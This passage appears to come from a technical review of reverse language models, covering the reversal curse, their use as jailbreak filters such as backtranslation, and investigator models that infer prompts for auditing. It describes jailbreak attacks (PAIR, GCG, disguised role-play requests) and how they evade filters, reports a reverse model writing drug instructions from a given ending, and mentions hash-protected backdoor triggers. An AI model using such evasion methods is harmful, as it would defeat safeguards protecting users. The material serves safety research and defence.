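The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in reading direction. Both models had the same architecture and settings and saw the same passages in the same order, but the reverse model received each passage's tokens in reverse order. The text came from CC-100, a collection of web pages sorted by language, and most models read 256 tokens at a time. The gap below is how much higher the reverse model's loss was than the forward model's.

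| Parameters | English gap | French gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The gap also widened as passages grew from 16 to 512 tokens, which suggests that it depends on connections between distant parts of a text. It appeared in all eleven languages tested, and in two older kinds of network as well as transformers, although a few of the smallest models did slightly better backwards in English. Retraining the tokenizer on reversed text made no difference.

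Larger models have not closed the gap. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained forward and backward models on 350 billion tokens of educational web pages and found a gap of 2.17% at 2 billion parameters and 2.44% at 8 billion. The absolute gap was 0.051 per token at both sizes (this and all later losses use natural logarithms), so the percentage rose only because the larger models had lower losses.

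The main evidence against the claim that text is harder to predict backwards comes from *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch in each direction and got nearly identical loss curves, although a gap of 1% or 2% is hard to see on a plot of training loss. More than half of the individual texts were easier to predict backwards than forwards.

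Yu and colleagues' more useful finding may be how much the easier direction varies between texts. A repetitive page from a software manual was easier to predict forwards, while an article about ladybirds in the garden was easier to predict backwards. The backward direction was easier more often for books and academic papers than for web pages.

### Multiplying and factoring

Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that text is harder to predict backwards because some relations are easier to compute in one direction than the other, even when both directions carry the same information. For example, multiplying two prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product.

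To test this, they trained a pair of 405-million-parameter models on 100 million strings. Each string contained two primes below 100,000, the smaller first, followed by their product. They wrote the product's digits in reverse, which makes multiplication easier to learn. The table compares each model's loss with the lowest possible loss.

| Part of the string | Forward: perfect | Forward: trained | Backward: perfect | Backward: trained |
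|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.6 | 22.2 | 17.6 | 30.0 |

In the forward direction, the primes are random, and the trained model predicted them as well as any model could. All of its excess loss came from the product, because it had only partly learned to multiply. A perfect reverse model would incur all its loss on the product and then predict both primes with certainty. The trained reverse model extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Given the larger prime as well, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, because that takes only a division.

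An ordinary program could factor these numbers instantly by trying each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000. The experiment therefore shows what a network of this size learns from examples, but it does not show that the task is infeasible.

Luo and colleagues reject the experiment, arguing that it reverses the logic of the problem instead of the order of the tokens. This seems mistaken, because both models read the same strings, one from each end, and the totals for perfect prediction match, as the theory requires. A better objection is that ordinary prose contains very little multiplication.

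Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore add a more general mechanism, based on sparsity. A relation is sparse if each output depends on only a few inputs, and the inverse of a sparse relation is usually less sparse. For example, four input bits, x₁ to x₄, could produce the outputs x₁, x₁+x₂, x₂+x₃ and x₃+x₄, where the sum of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each output depends on at most two inputs. A reverse model reads the outputs and must first predict x₄, which is the sum of all four outputs.

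In tests on strings of bits, models learned sparser relations more easily. When a sparse relation was changed slightly after training, the forward models adapted a little faster than the backward ones. With six bits changed, the loss after 400 training steps was 0.367 for the forward models and 0.387 for the backward models.

This mechanism could favour either direction, so they also need to explain why human language favours the forward one. They suggest that people learn language by hearing it in order, so changes to a language spread only if they are easy to learn in that order. The idea is plausible, but they tested it only on artificial data, and it does not explain why the gap in French is more than three times the gap in English.

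### An objective without a direction

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the standard training objective does not distinguish between forward and backward text, because reversing the training text leaves the loss formula the same after some relabelling. Sahasrabudhe considers this a limitation, because human reasoning runs from premises to conclusions and the objective does nothing to encourage that.

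The formula has no preferred direction, and the minimum loss is the same either way. But Sahasrabudhe also predicts that matched forward and reverse training runs will have indistinguishable learning curves, which doesn't follow. The proof reverses both the text and the rule about which tokens the network can use, which gives back the original forward task under new labels. A real reverse model has to learn different conditional probabilities, which may be harder to learn. The paper includes no experiments.

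Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models, with up to 774 million parameters, on neuroscience papers in forward, backward and scrambled order. They used the same tokenizer throughout and began every passage with a start marker. The forward models still had slightly lower perplexity than the backward ones, and their advantage grew with model size. The models trained on scrambled text did far worse than both, even though the minimum perplexity is theoretically the same for all three orders.

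We can therefore infer little from the equal-loss theorem about what a network will learn. Trained networks attended most to nearby tokens and the most distant ones. Reversal keeps neighbouring tokens next to each other, which is probably why it makes prediction only slightly harder. Nando Tezoh and colleagues note that a reverse model learns its own attention patterns and internal representations. In the GPT-2 models, forward and backward attention looked broadly similar, but the representations diverged in the deeper layers.

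### What the gap costs an auditor

A model with higher perplexity isn't necessarily worse at a given task. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained an earlier set of GPT-2 models on the same kind of neuroscience papers, reversing the text character by character for the backward models. They tested the models on 200 pairs of abstracts, each with one abstract reporting a study's real results and one reporting altered results. They took the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

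The backward models had higher perplexity than the forward models at every size but were at least as accurate. The largest models of both kinds beat human experts. This study used a different tokenizer for each direction, which makes its perplexities hard to compare, but the corrected experiment in 2025 again found no significant difference in accuracy. However, a model can have a higher loss without being less accurate on this test, because an equal increase in loss on both abstracts cancels out.

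An excess loss of 0.051 per token, as in Zhang and colleagues' models, adds up to roughly 1 over a twenty-token prompt. On average, the reverse model would give the right prompt a little over a third of the probability it would have without the gap, so an auditor could compensate by sampling about three times as many drafts. For a model the size of Pfau and colleagues', the English gap in the table above would lower the probability of a ten-token prefix by only about 14%, so the inherent difficulty they mention must come mostly from something else.

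These estimates assume that the excess loss is spread evenly over a text, which it may not be. Yu and colleagues found that backward predictions started out worse than forward ones, improved steadily with more context, and became better than forward ones partway through. If that holds generally, a reverse model may predict most accurately when it reaches the prompt after a long response.

The gap also varies widely between tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave their models eleven multiple-choice tests. The forward models chose the answer most probable given the question, and the reverse models chose the answer that made the question most probable. The reverse models scored higher on four of the tests, at both model sizes and with both training sets.

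On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 2-billion-parameter reverse model trained on educational pages scored 28.8% and the matching forward model 24.4%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether models can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, the reverse model scored 42.2% and the forward model 60.6%. Neither result could have been predicted from a 2% gap in loss.

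Part of the reverse models' advantage may come from the scoring. A forward model splits its probability between wordings such as "dog" and "puppy", which can penalize a correct answer. The reverse models avoid much of this problem because they score the same question given each possible answer.

### The reversal curse

A separate problem is that forward models can fail to use facts backwards. A model that has learned only that "Ada Finch runs the Harbour Bakery" may be unable to answer the question "Who runs the Harbour Bakery?" Two research groups reported this failure, now known as the reversal curse, in 2023. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, which could supply the next line of the US national anthem but not the previous one.

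The curse applies to facts stored in a model's weights. If the sentence about Ada Finch is in the prompt, a model can usually answer questions in either direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every swap of terms counts as a reversal. "A robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin. A fair test needs the correct inverse relation, such as "is run by" for "runs".

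The reversal curse is a reason to be careful about asking an ordinary chatbot which prompt led to a reply. The chatbot was trained to produce replies from prompts. A reverse model trained on the same conversations learns to predict the prompt from the reply, which is what the auditor needs.

#### Reverse training

Golovneva and colleagues tried to cure forward models by training them on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed. They tried several ways of reversing it:

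| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Ada Finch runs the Harbour Bakery in Leeds |
| Reverse every word | Leeds in Bakery Harbour the runs Finch Ada |
| Reverse but keep names intact | Leeds in Harbour Bakery the runs Ada Finch |
| Reverse random chunks | in Leeds / the Harbour Bakery / Ada Finch runs |

(They also reversed individual tokens, which is like reversing words but can split a word into pieces.)

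Training on reversed text worked better when the reversal kept names intact. On an artificial task where standard training scored 0%, reversing the order of all words scored 95.8% with two-word names but only 2.0% with five-word names, while keeping names intact scored 100% with both. A model that has only seen "Finch Ada" in the reversed text apparently has trouble writing "Ada Finch". A pure reverse language model doesn't have this problem, because it writes the whole prompt backwards and the user flips the result.

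They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on invented celebrities. When the training sentences gave the name first, the model produced none of the names from descriptions after standard training and 99% of them after training with random chunks. When the description came first, its accuracy at producing descriptions from names rose from 4% to 70%.

The gains were much smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter model had to name the celebrity child of a given parent, with ten tries per question. It succeeded 3.9% of the time after standard training and 10.4% after the best form of reverse training. With the same total compute, reverse training with random chunks lowered the average score on standard benchmarks by 0.6 points.

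#### Where the finding stands now

The reversal curse is weaker in recent large models but still measurable. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it could reproduce in their original context. With reasoning, the difference shrank from 9 points to 2.

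On multiple-choice questions, the models did at least as well in reverse as directly. The researchers conclude that the models have stored the link between the two entities but have trouble recalling it in the less familiar direction. Many of these facts probably appear online in both orders, so the test may understate how badly a model reverses a fact it has seen in only one order.

The curse also no longer looks like a fundamental limit of forward models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing only the fine-tuning data. Diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens and aren't tied to left-to-right order, can still be affected, and *DiffER* (2026) addresses the curse in these models.

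In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested what training models need to recall facts in reverse. They trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences and then asked for facts in reverse, which in the bakery example would mean asking for Ada Finch. Accuracy was between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the test set, when training sometimes hid the entity that the reverse question would ask for, and 0% when training never hid it.

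The cured models also seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately, although the analysis could have missed a more complex link between them. So a model used for prompt inversion needs to be trained to predict prompts, since it is unlikely to learn this from predicting replies.

### Three limits on working backwards

A reverse model can fail to find a prompt for several reasons, and the remedies differ. (The effect of safety training on the target model, covered earlier, is a separate problem.)

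| Limit | More data or a larger model | More samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse models predict slightly worse | Helps, though a forward model of the same size stays ahead | Helps cheaply |
| Many prompts share one output | Doesn't remove the ambiguity | Finds more working prompts, but can't identify the original |
| The output depends on a function that is infeasible to invert | Doesn't help | Doesn't help at any practical number |

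The prediction gap is the mildest of these problems. An auditor can get better backward predictions by using a larger model. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reverse model had a loss of 2.138, lower than the 2.345 of their 2-billion-parameter forward model. More training may not close the gap, though. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained their Greek models on the same text a second time, the gap hardly changed.

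Even a perfect reverse model can't tell which prompt produced an output that several prompts share, such as the answer "1962" in the trivia experiment. If the answer is 12 and the question multiplied two single-digit numbers, the question could have been 2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 or 6 × 2, and a perfect reverse model gives each a probability of one quarter. An auditor who needs the original question has to gather more evidence, such as several replies to the same prompt.

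Ambiguity and computational difficulty both make a reverse model less accurate, so they are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them using multiplication of numbers with up to four digits. Their forward model picked the correct product from four options 99.8% of the time. The reverse model, which scored each option by the probability of the two factors given that option, was correct 59.7% of the time.

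The researchers then gave the reverse model one of the factors, which removed the ambiguity by leaving only a division. Its accuracy rose to 60.9%, a difference within the noise, so almost all of its shortfall came from computation. When the researchers wrote the product first, the model working from product to factors scored 97.8%, and giving it one factor raised that to 99.9%, so ambiguity explained most of this much smaller shortfall.

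An auditor can partly tell these cases apart by running the drafts on the target model. If the drafts produce the target output but differ from the original prompt, the output is ambiguous. If none does, the reverse model may be too weak, or the output may depend on a function that is infeasible to invert.

A cryptographic hash is believed to be such a function. It turns an input into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute, but no one knows a practical way to recover a random input from its fingerprint. Suppose a company's assistant reveals the staff menu only when a message contains a random 128-bit code, and the system stores only the code's hash. The hash leaves almost no ambiguity about the code, and anyone can check a guess immediately. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

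If the hash is as strong as cryptographers believe, training a reverse model on other codes and their hashes would not narrow the search. The auditor would have to get the code from someone who knows it, or inspect the system and bypass the check. An attacker can protect a backdoor trigger in the same way, as discussed in a later section.

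## Large reverse models and their use as safety filters

Pfau and colleagues' reverse model had 160 million parameters. Two later projects trained far larger ones and used them mainly to check a forward model's answers. One check is a safety filter, which generates questions that an answer might respond to and blocks the answer if those questions look harmful. This is prompt inversion, but the guesses can be much rougher than an auditor needs.

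### LEDOM

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025, revised for the ACL conference in 2026) trained reverse language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens: 284 billion of general text, 103 billion of mathematics and 48 billion of code. For each size, they also trained a forward model with the same architecture, tokenizer and data. Each 7-billion-parameter model took about 628 hours to train on 64 GPUs. The reverse models learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss, like most of those in the previous section.

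On standard tests the reverse models mostly did worse. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Guessing | Forward 2B | Reverse 2B | Forward 7B | Reverse 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | near 0 | 40.2 | 19.8 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | near 0 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | near 0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
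| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 37.8 |

The reverse model beat the forward model only on OpenBookQA and BoolQ, and only at the smaller size. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that reverse models still grasp meaning, but neither result supports that. On OpenBookQA, all four models scored near chance. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so a model would score about 62% by always answering yes and 38% by always answering no. The two reverse models' scores are very close to these figures. HellaSwag is better evidence, because the larger reverse model scored far above chance there and within five points of its forward counterpart.

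The test format probably explains much of the GSM8K score. The reverse model read the question and then had to write the solution backwards, with the last step before the first and the result of each sum before its terms. An auditor would instead give it the solution and ask for the question. Yin and colleagues offer only selected examples of that task. In one, the model received a solution that multiplies 3 eggs a day by 7 days and wrote a question about how many eggs Alyssa's cat eats in a week. They didn't measure how often the model recovers a prompt, or how often its prompts work on a target model.

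### Checking an answer by its question

They did test the reverse model as a judge of answers. A forward model writes several answers y to a question x, and each answer gets the score

p(y|x)^(1−λ) · p(x|y)^λ

The forward model supplies the first factor and the reverse model supplies the second. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the reverse model's weight. If both models were exact, then by Bayes' rule the logarithm of this score would be log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), plus a term that is the same for every answer. The score is therefore lower for answers that are likely regardless of the question.

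In one of the paper's examples, Carla is downloading a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute. After 40% of it has downloaded, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. The forward model's top-ranked answer was 140, from a solution in which the download resumed where it had stopped. The combined score selected an answer of 160. Nothing in the wrong solution indicates that the download starts over, so the reverse model presumably gave that part of the question a low probability.

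Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the reverse model on 100,000 maths examples, then used it to choose among answers from three forward models that specialise in maths. QwenMath-7B solved 78.0% of 500 competition problems when it wrote a single answer by always taking the most likely token, and 80.8% when the combined score chose among sampled answers. The largest gain was on the AMC 2023 contest, where DeepSeekMath-7B rose from 12.5% (5 of 40 problems) to 27.5% (11 of 40), but picking one of its sampled answers at random already gave 18.6%.

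The comparison leaves out two obvious baselines: choosing the sampled answer to which the forward model assigns the highest probability, and choosing the most frequent answer. Without them, it is hard to tell how much the reverse model contributes. The paper gives the number of sampled answers as 64 in one place and 4 in another. Its proof that the score penalises wrong answers doesn't help much, because it assumes that a wrong answer makes the question less probable, which is the point in doubt.

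### One unsafe output

Yin and colleagues warn that the safeguards of forward models don't carry over to reverse generation. Their evidence is a single selected case in which they gave the model a closing line congratulating the reader on learning to make drugs, and it wrote detailed instructions for making a fictional drug.

This evidence is thin because it includes no rate over many such prompts and no matching trial of a forward model. LEDOM had also had no safety training, so it had no safeguards that reversal could weaken, and a forward model at the same stage would probably continue a harmful text too. A proper test would give a forward and a reverse model equivalent refusal training and then compare them.

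The warning is still plausible. Refusal training teaches a model what to write after a harmful request, but a reverse model starts from the end of a text, when the request isn't yet in its context. Anyone who releases such a model should assume that it will write harmful material when given a suitable ending. Yin and colleagues recommend content filters designed for reversed text.

### Time Reversed Language Models

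Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, use the name Time Reversed Language Models (TRLM) for any model that works from a response to a question. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Only some of these models read text backwards:

- TRLM-Ba is a reverse language model, trained from scratch on reversed tokens.
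- TRLM-Fo is an ordinary forward model. It reads a response followed by the words "is the answer to question:" and then writes the question in normal order.
- TRLM-FoBa saw text in both orders during training and can work either way.

Comparing a forward model, TRLM-Fo and TRLM-Ba separates the effect of reversing the task from the effect of reversing the tokens. In one test, each model chose the best of 16 answers by Gemini Pro 1.0, and a judge compared the choice with an answer by GPT-4. The forward model, which scored each answer given the question, won about 24% of the time, no better than taking a single answer. TRLM-Fo, which scored the question given each answer, won 29%, and TRLM-Ba, which also reverses the tokens, won 32%. When the answers came from Mixtral 8x22B, TRLM-Fo and TRLM-Ba tied at about 32%.

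The same pattern appeared when the models searched for medical documents that answer a query. Scoring documents given the query achieved 3.9 out of 100 on a ranking measure, compared with 48.1 for TRLM-Fo and 43.2 for TRLM-Ba. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, as in the multiple-choice tests of the previous section, because only the reversed methods score the same text, the query, for every document. Reversing the task helped in all of these tests, while reversing the tokens helped in some and hurt in others.

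### Filtering by inferred questions

An input filter reads the user's message, so a disguised request can fool it. An output filter reads the reply, and it tends to react to alarming words even in a harmless context. Yerram and colleagues try to get the advantages of both by turning the reply back into questions:

1. Run the input filter on the user's message, and reject the message if the filter flags it.
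2. Otherwise let the target model answer, but hold the answer back.
3. Have a TRLM generate several questions that the answer might respond to.
4. Run the same input filter on each of those questions.
5. Block the answer if the number of flagged questions exceeds a threshold. Otherwise release it.

Suppose someone gets the café's secret scone recipe by asking for a play in which a retired baker dictates it to her grandson. The input filter misses this because the prompt looks like a request for a play. The TRLM works backwards from the response, which contains the quantities of flour and butter, and generates questions such as "How does the café make its scones?", which the filter detects.

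The researchers used GPT-3.5 as the input filter and took their attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of user-submitted jailbreaks. GPT-4 judged 472 of 1,037 prompt-response pairs harmful, and the main test set was the 72 of those whose prompts the GPT-3.5 filter had missed. A set labelled by people supplied about 11 more that the filter had missed. To measure false alarms, the researchers used 49 ordinary questions and 48 harder ones, written by GPT-4, whose harmless answers contain alarming words.

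| Model | Flagged questions needed to block | Attacks missed | Hard safe questions blocked | Ordinary questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRLM-Fo | 3 | 36% | 17% | 2% |
| TRLM-Fo | 5 | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| TRLM-Fo | 7 | 71% | 6% | 0% |
| TRLM-Ba | 3 | 53% | 0% | 8% |
| TRLM-Ba | 5 | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| TRLM-Ba | 7 | 69% | 0% | 2% |

Yerram and colleagues conclude that TRLM-Ba clearly outperforms the others. The table is more mixed than that. TRLM-Fo caught more attacks at the two lower thresholds but blocked many of the hard safe questions. TRLM-Ba blocked none of those, but at the lowest threshold it blocked 8% of ordinary questions, which a public chatbot could hardly afford. If false alarms have to stay rare, TRLM-Ba has a slight edge: it missed 47 of the 72 attacks at the middle threshold, while TRLM-Fo missed 51 at the highest. (For a fine-tuned version of TRLM-Fo, the paper reports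 that 3% and 1% of the hard safe questions were blocked. Neither is possible with 48 questions, so that column may hold counts. In that case TRLM-Fo's 17% would really be 35%.)

The overall benefit is moderate. The input filter alone missed 72 of the 472 harmful prompts, or 15%. Adding TRLM-Ba at its lowest threshold would cut that to 8%, and adding TRLM-Fo would cut it to just under 6%. The results pool all the attacks, so they don't show which kinds get through. Also, nobody had designed those attacks to evade this filter.

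### Backtranslation

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had already built a similar defence without training any model in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. They show an ordinary chat model the target model's response and ask it to guess the user's request, choosing the most harmful one if several would fit. They then send the guess to the target model, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. This uses the target model's own refusal training as the input filter.

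Bad guesses at the prompt can make the system refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues therefore discard a guess if the target model, given that guess, assigns the start of the response an average log-probability below −2 per token (a perplexity above about 7.4). This check slightly weakens the defence, because a well-trained target model gives a harmful response a low probability after a plain harmful request, so the check can discard a correct guess. Tightening the limit from −2 to −1 raised PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 6% to 10%.

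They tested the defence on 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10, and in most of the tests only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rate without the defence and then with it.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 92% → 2% |
| AutoDAN (evolves readable prompts) | 36% → 2% | 60% → 2% | 96% → 4% |
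| PAIR, run on the undefended model | 64% → 12% | 36% → 2% | 92% → 6% |
| PAIR, run on the defended model | 64% → 24% | 36% → 6% | 92% → 44% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 92% → 30% | not tested | not tested |

The fourth row is the most informative because PAIR could try again after a refusal, as real attackers can. Its success rate on Vicuna was 44%. Vicuna has had little safety training, so it is also less likely to refuse an inferred request. GCG and AutoDAN were never run against the defended system because they need a probability for the target output, which a system with several stages doesn't provide in any simple way.

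The defence reduced answer quality only slightly on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Vicuna's average rating on harmless questions fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10, and to 6.11 without the check on bad guesses. Answering a harmless question took 87 seconds with the defence, up from 42. Reading only the first 20 tokens of the second reply, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds.

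### Whether the filter needs a reverse model

A filter that guesses the prompt from a response probably doesn't need a reverse model. When Wang and colleagues defended Vicuna with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or Vicuna itself as the guessing model, the attack success rate stayed between 2% and 8% for all three attacks they tried. In the DeepMind tests, a forward model with a five-word prompt caught more attacks than the reverse model at some thresholds. Reversed tokens may lead to fewer false alarms on sensitive but harmless topics, but the evidence comes from only 48 questions and a column with impossible entries. Neither paper compares its filter with the other's on the same attacks.

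Newer defences also do without reverse models. In *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs' Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask an ordinary model to state the intention behind a request and decide whether to refuse it. If the request passes, the model repeats the check using only the response. This second check suits attacks that spread a request over several innocent-looking messages, because the harmful material still has to appear in a reply. With both checks, the success rate of 144 such attacks written by people fell from 58% to 1.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to zero on Llama-3.3-70B. They compared the method with seven other defences, but not with backtranslation.

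*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, a system that works without generating a prompt. It compares short stretches of the user's prompt with short stretches of the response and keeps those that match in meaning. In the scone example, it would drop most of the play and keep the words about the recipe. It then measures how strongly the remaining text activates a pattern inside the target model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. SENTINEL repeats this check while the model is writing, so it can stop a response partway. It held attack success below 5% on Mistral-7B and close to 3% on Llama-3-8B, and Chen and colleagues report that it also withstood attacks aimed at the matching step. Unlike a separate guessing model, it needs access to the target model's internal activity.

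Independent tests of backtranslation are scarce. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the 12 defences it implements, but describes it as translating text across languages, which is a different method. The paper's wider results suggest when an added filter is worth having. Without any defence, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but more than 20% on DeepSeek-R1. Some of the stronger defences lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%.

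### Why the gist is enough

Filtering is easier than discovery partly because the filter already has a response from the target model, often a long one. Yin and colleagues point to an identity about entropy H, the average uncertainty about a text:

H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

When responses Y vary more than prompts X, which is usual for long responses, it is easier to guess the prompt from the response than the response from the prompt. The prompt's exact wording may still be impossible to recover, but the filter can work without it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the attacker disguised a request for a plan to steal from a charity as a criminal mastermind's heist. The inferred prompt, "Steal from a high-value target," mentioned neither the charity nor the mastermind, but GPT-3.5 still refused it.

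A filter can also work when many of its guesses are wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose it independently samples 20 guesses at the question behind an answer and blocks the answer if at least three are flagged. If only one guess in five about a harmful answer is flagged, the filter blocks that answer 79% of the time. If one guess in fifty about a harmless answer is flagged by mistake, it blocks fewer than 1% of harmless answers.

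Discovery tolerates much less error in the inferred prompt than filtering does, because the prompt has to make the target model produce the output. The backtranslation defence succeeds when the target model refuses the inferred prompt, and a refused prompt is useless as a jailbreak. On Vicuna, PAIR's prompts worked for 46 of the 50 requests, and the defence stopped all but 3 of those attacks. Almost all the inferred prompts therefore stated the harmful request clearly enough to trigger a refusal and would have failed as attacks. An auditor who wants a working jailbreak also has to recover the wording that disguised the request, and the response may contain little evidence of it.

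The model that guesses the request from the response can't always recover its gist. Wang and colleagues expect trouble with attacks that use ciphers, since the model may not be able to read the response. Filters of this kind also look for harm in the request, so they miss harmful answers to innocent questions. If a hospital's assistant states a wrong dose, the model will guess an ordinary question about dosage, which no input filter should block.

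## Investigator models that infer a prompt from a response

An auditor needs a prompt that makes the target model produce a given output, while a safety filter can work from a rough guess at the prompt. Li and colleagues trained inverse models, which they called investigators, to write prompts for auditing. Each investigator reads a target output and writes a prompt for one target model, usually Llama-3.1 8B. Four of the seven researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. A first version of the work dates to October 2024, according to Transluce's *Research* page.

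GCG starts a new search for every target output. An investigator model does most of its searching during training, on thousands of outputs, and can then generate prompts for a new output straight away. This approach, called amortised search, takes a lot of compute for training, but the auditor only has to train the model once.

### Word order and training data

Unlike a reverse language model, an investigator processes the response and generates the prompt in normal word order, as TRLM-Fo does. By the chain rule, either order can represent any posterior over prompts. In practice, normal order let Li and colleagues fine-tune an existing forward model, while LEDOM had to be trained from scratch.

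The training data probably matters more than the word order. Pfau and colleagues' reverse model learned what tends to come before a sentence in ordinary text. An investigator learns from the target model's own replies, so its training data reflects what that model refuses. Nothing prevents an auditor from fine-tuning a reverse language model on the same replies. (In the conference version of their paper, Li and colleagues call the first stage of their method "a reverse model", but they mean that it reverses the task, not the tokens.)

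### The objective

Let p be the target model's probabilities and q(x|y) the probability that the investigator writes prompt x when given output y. Training tries to maximise the average, over target outputs and the investigator's prompts for them, of

log p(y|x) − β₁ · log q(x|y) + β₂ · log p(x)

The first term is the reward, which is higher when the prompt makes the output more probable. The second term encourages diversity. Its average is β₁ times the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is higher when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third term encourages fluency, because p(x) is tiny for gibberish. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much diversity and fluency count.

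When both weights are 1, the objective is equivalent to posterior inference. Bayes' rule lets us replace log p(y|x) + log p(x) with log p(x|y) + log p(y), and the objective for a single output becomes

log p(y) − KL( q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y) )

The term log p(y) doesn't depend on the investigator, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals the posterior. So the best possible investigator would generate each prompt with its posterior probability.

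Li and colleagues didn't use those weights. In their first experiment β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. For general weights, the best investigator gives each prompt a probability proportional to

p(y|x)^(1/β₁) · p(x)^(β₂/β₁)

The table applies this formula to the three prompts invented in the first section for the response "No, the capital is Canberra." The last column sets both weights to 0.1, as the method's first round of reinforcement effectively does.

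| Prompt | Both weights 1 (the posterior) | β₁ = 0.6, β₂ = 0.1 | Both weights 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sydney the capital city of Australia? | 95.5% | 0.5% | effectively 0 |
| Repeat after me: No, the capital is Canberra. | 4.5% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| Ten unrelated tokens that happen to work | effectively 0 | 0.001% | effectively 0 |

With small weights the likelihood dominates, and the prompt with the highest likelihood usually asks the model to copy. Li and colleagues found that some investigators wrote little except "repeat after me" prompts. They attribute this to the training algorithm, which tends to reduce variety. The table suggests that the objective also contributes, since even a perfect optimiser would favour copying at these settings.

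### Four stages of training

1. Make the data. Li and colleagues take prompts from an existing collection, run the target model on each and save the reply. It is easy to get a reply from a prompt and hard to get a prompt from a reply, so they use the easy direction to produce examples for the hard one.
2. Swap the roles. They fine-tune the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. This already approximates the posterior, with the collection of prompts serving as the prior, but the investigator sees few harmful replies because the target model rarely writes any.
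3. Reinforce what works. For each target output the investigator writes several prompts, and the target model's log p(y|x) shows which prompt in each pair is better.
4. Penalise what it has already found. They train further investigators in the same way, but lower the reward for prompts that earlier ones would have written.

Stage 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on comparisons. For a better prompt x⁺ and a worse one x⁻, it maximises

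log σ( β · log [q(x⁺|y) / q_ref(x⁺|y)] − β · log [q(x⁻|y) / q_ref(x⁻|y)] )

Here q_ref is the investigator before the update, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the better prompt relative to the worse one, and a larger β keeps the investigator closer to q_ref. The objective requires the investigator to stay close to p(x), but the algorithm keeps it close to q_ref instead, so its link to the posterior is looser than the mathematics implies.

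The reward in stage 4 is

log p(y|x) − λ · log q_prev(x|y), with λ = β₁ − β₂

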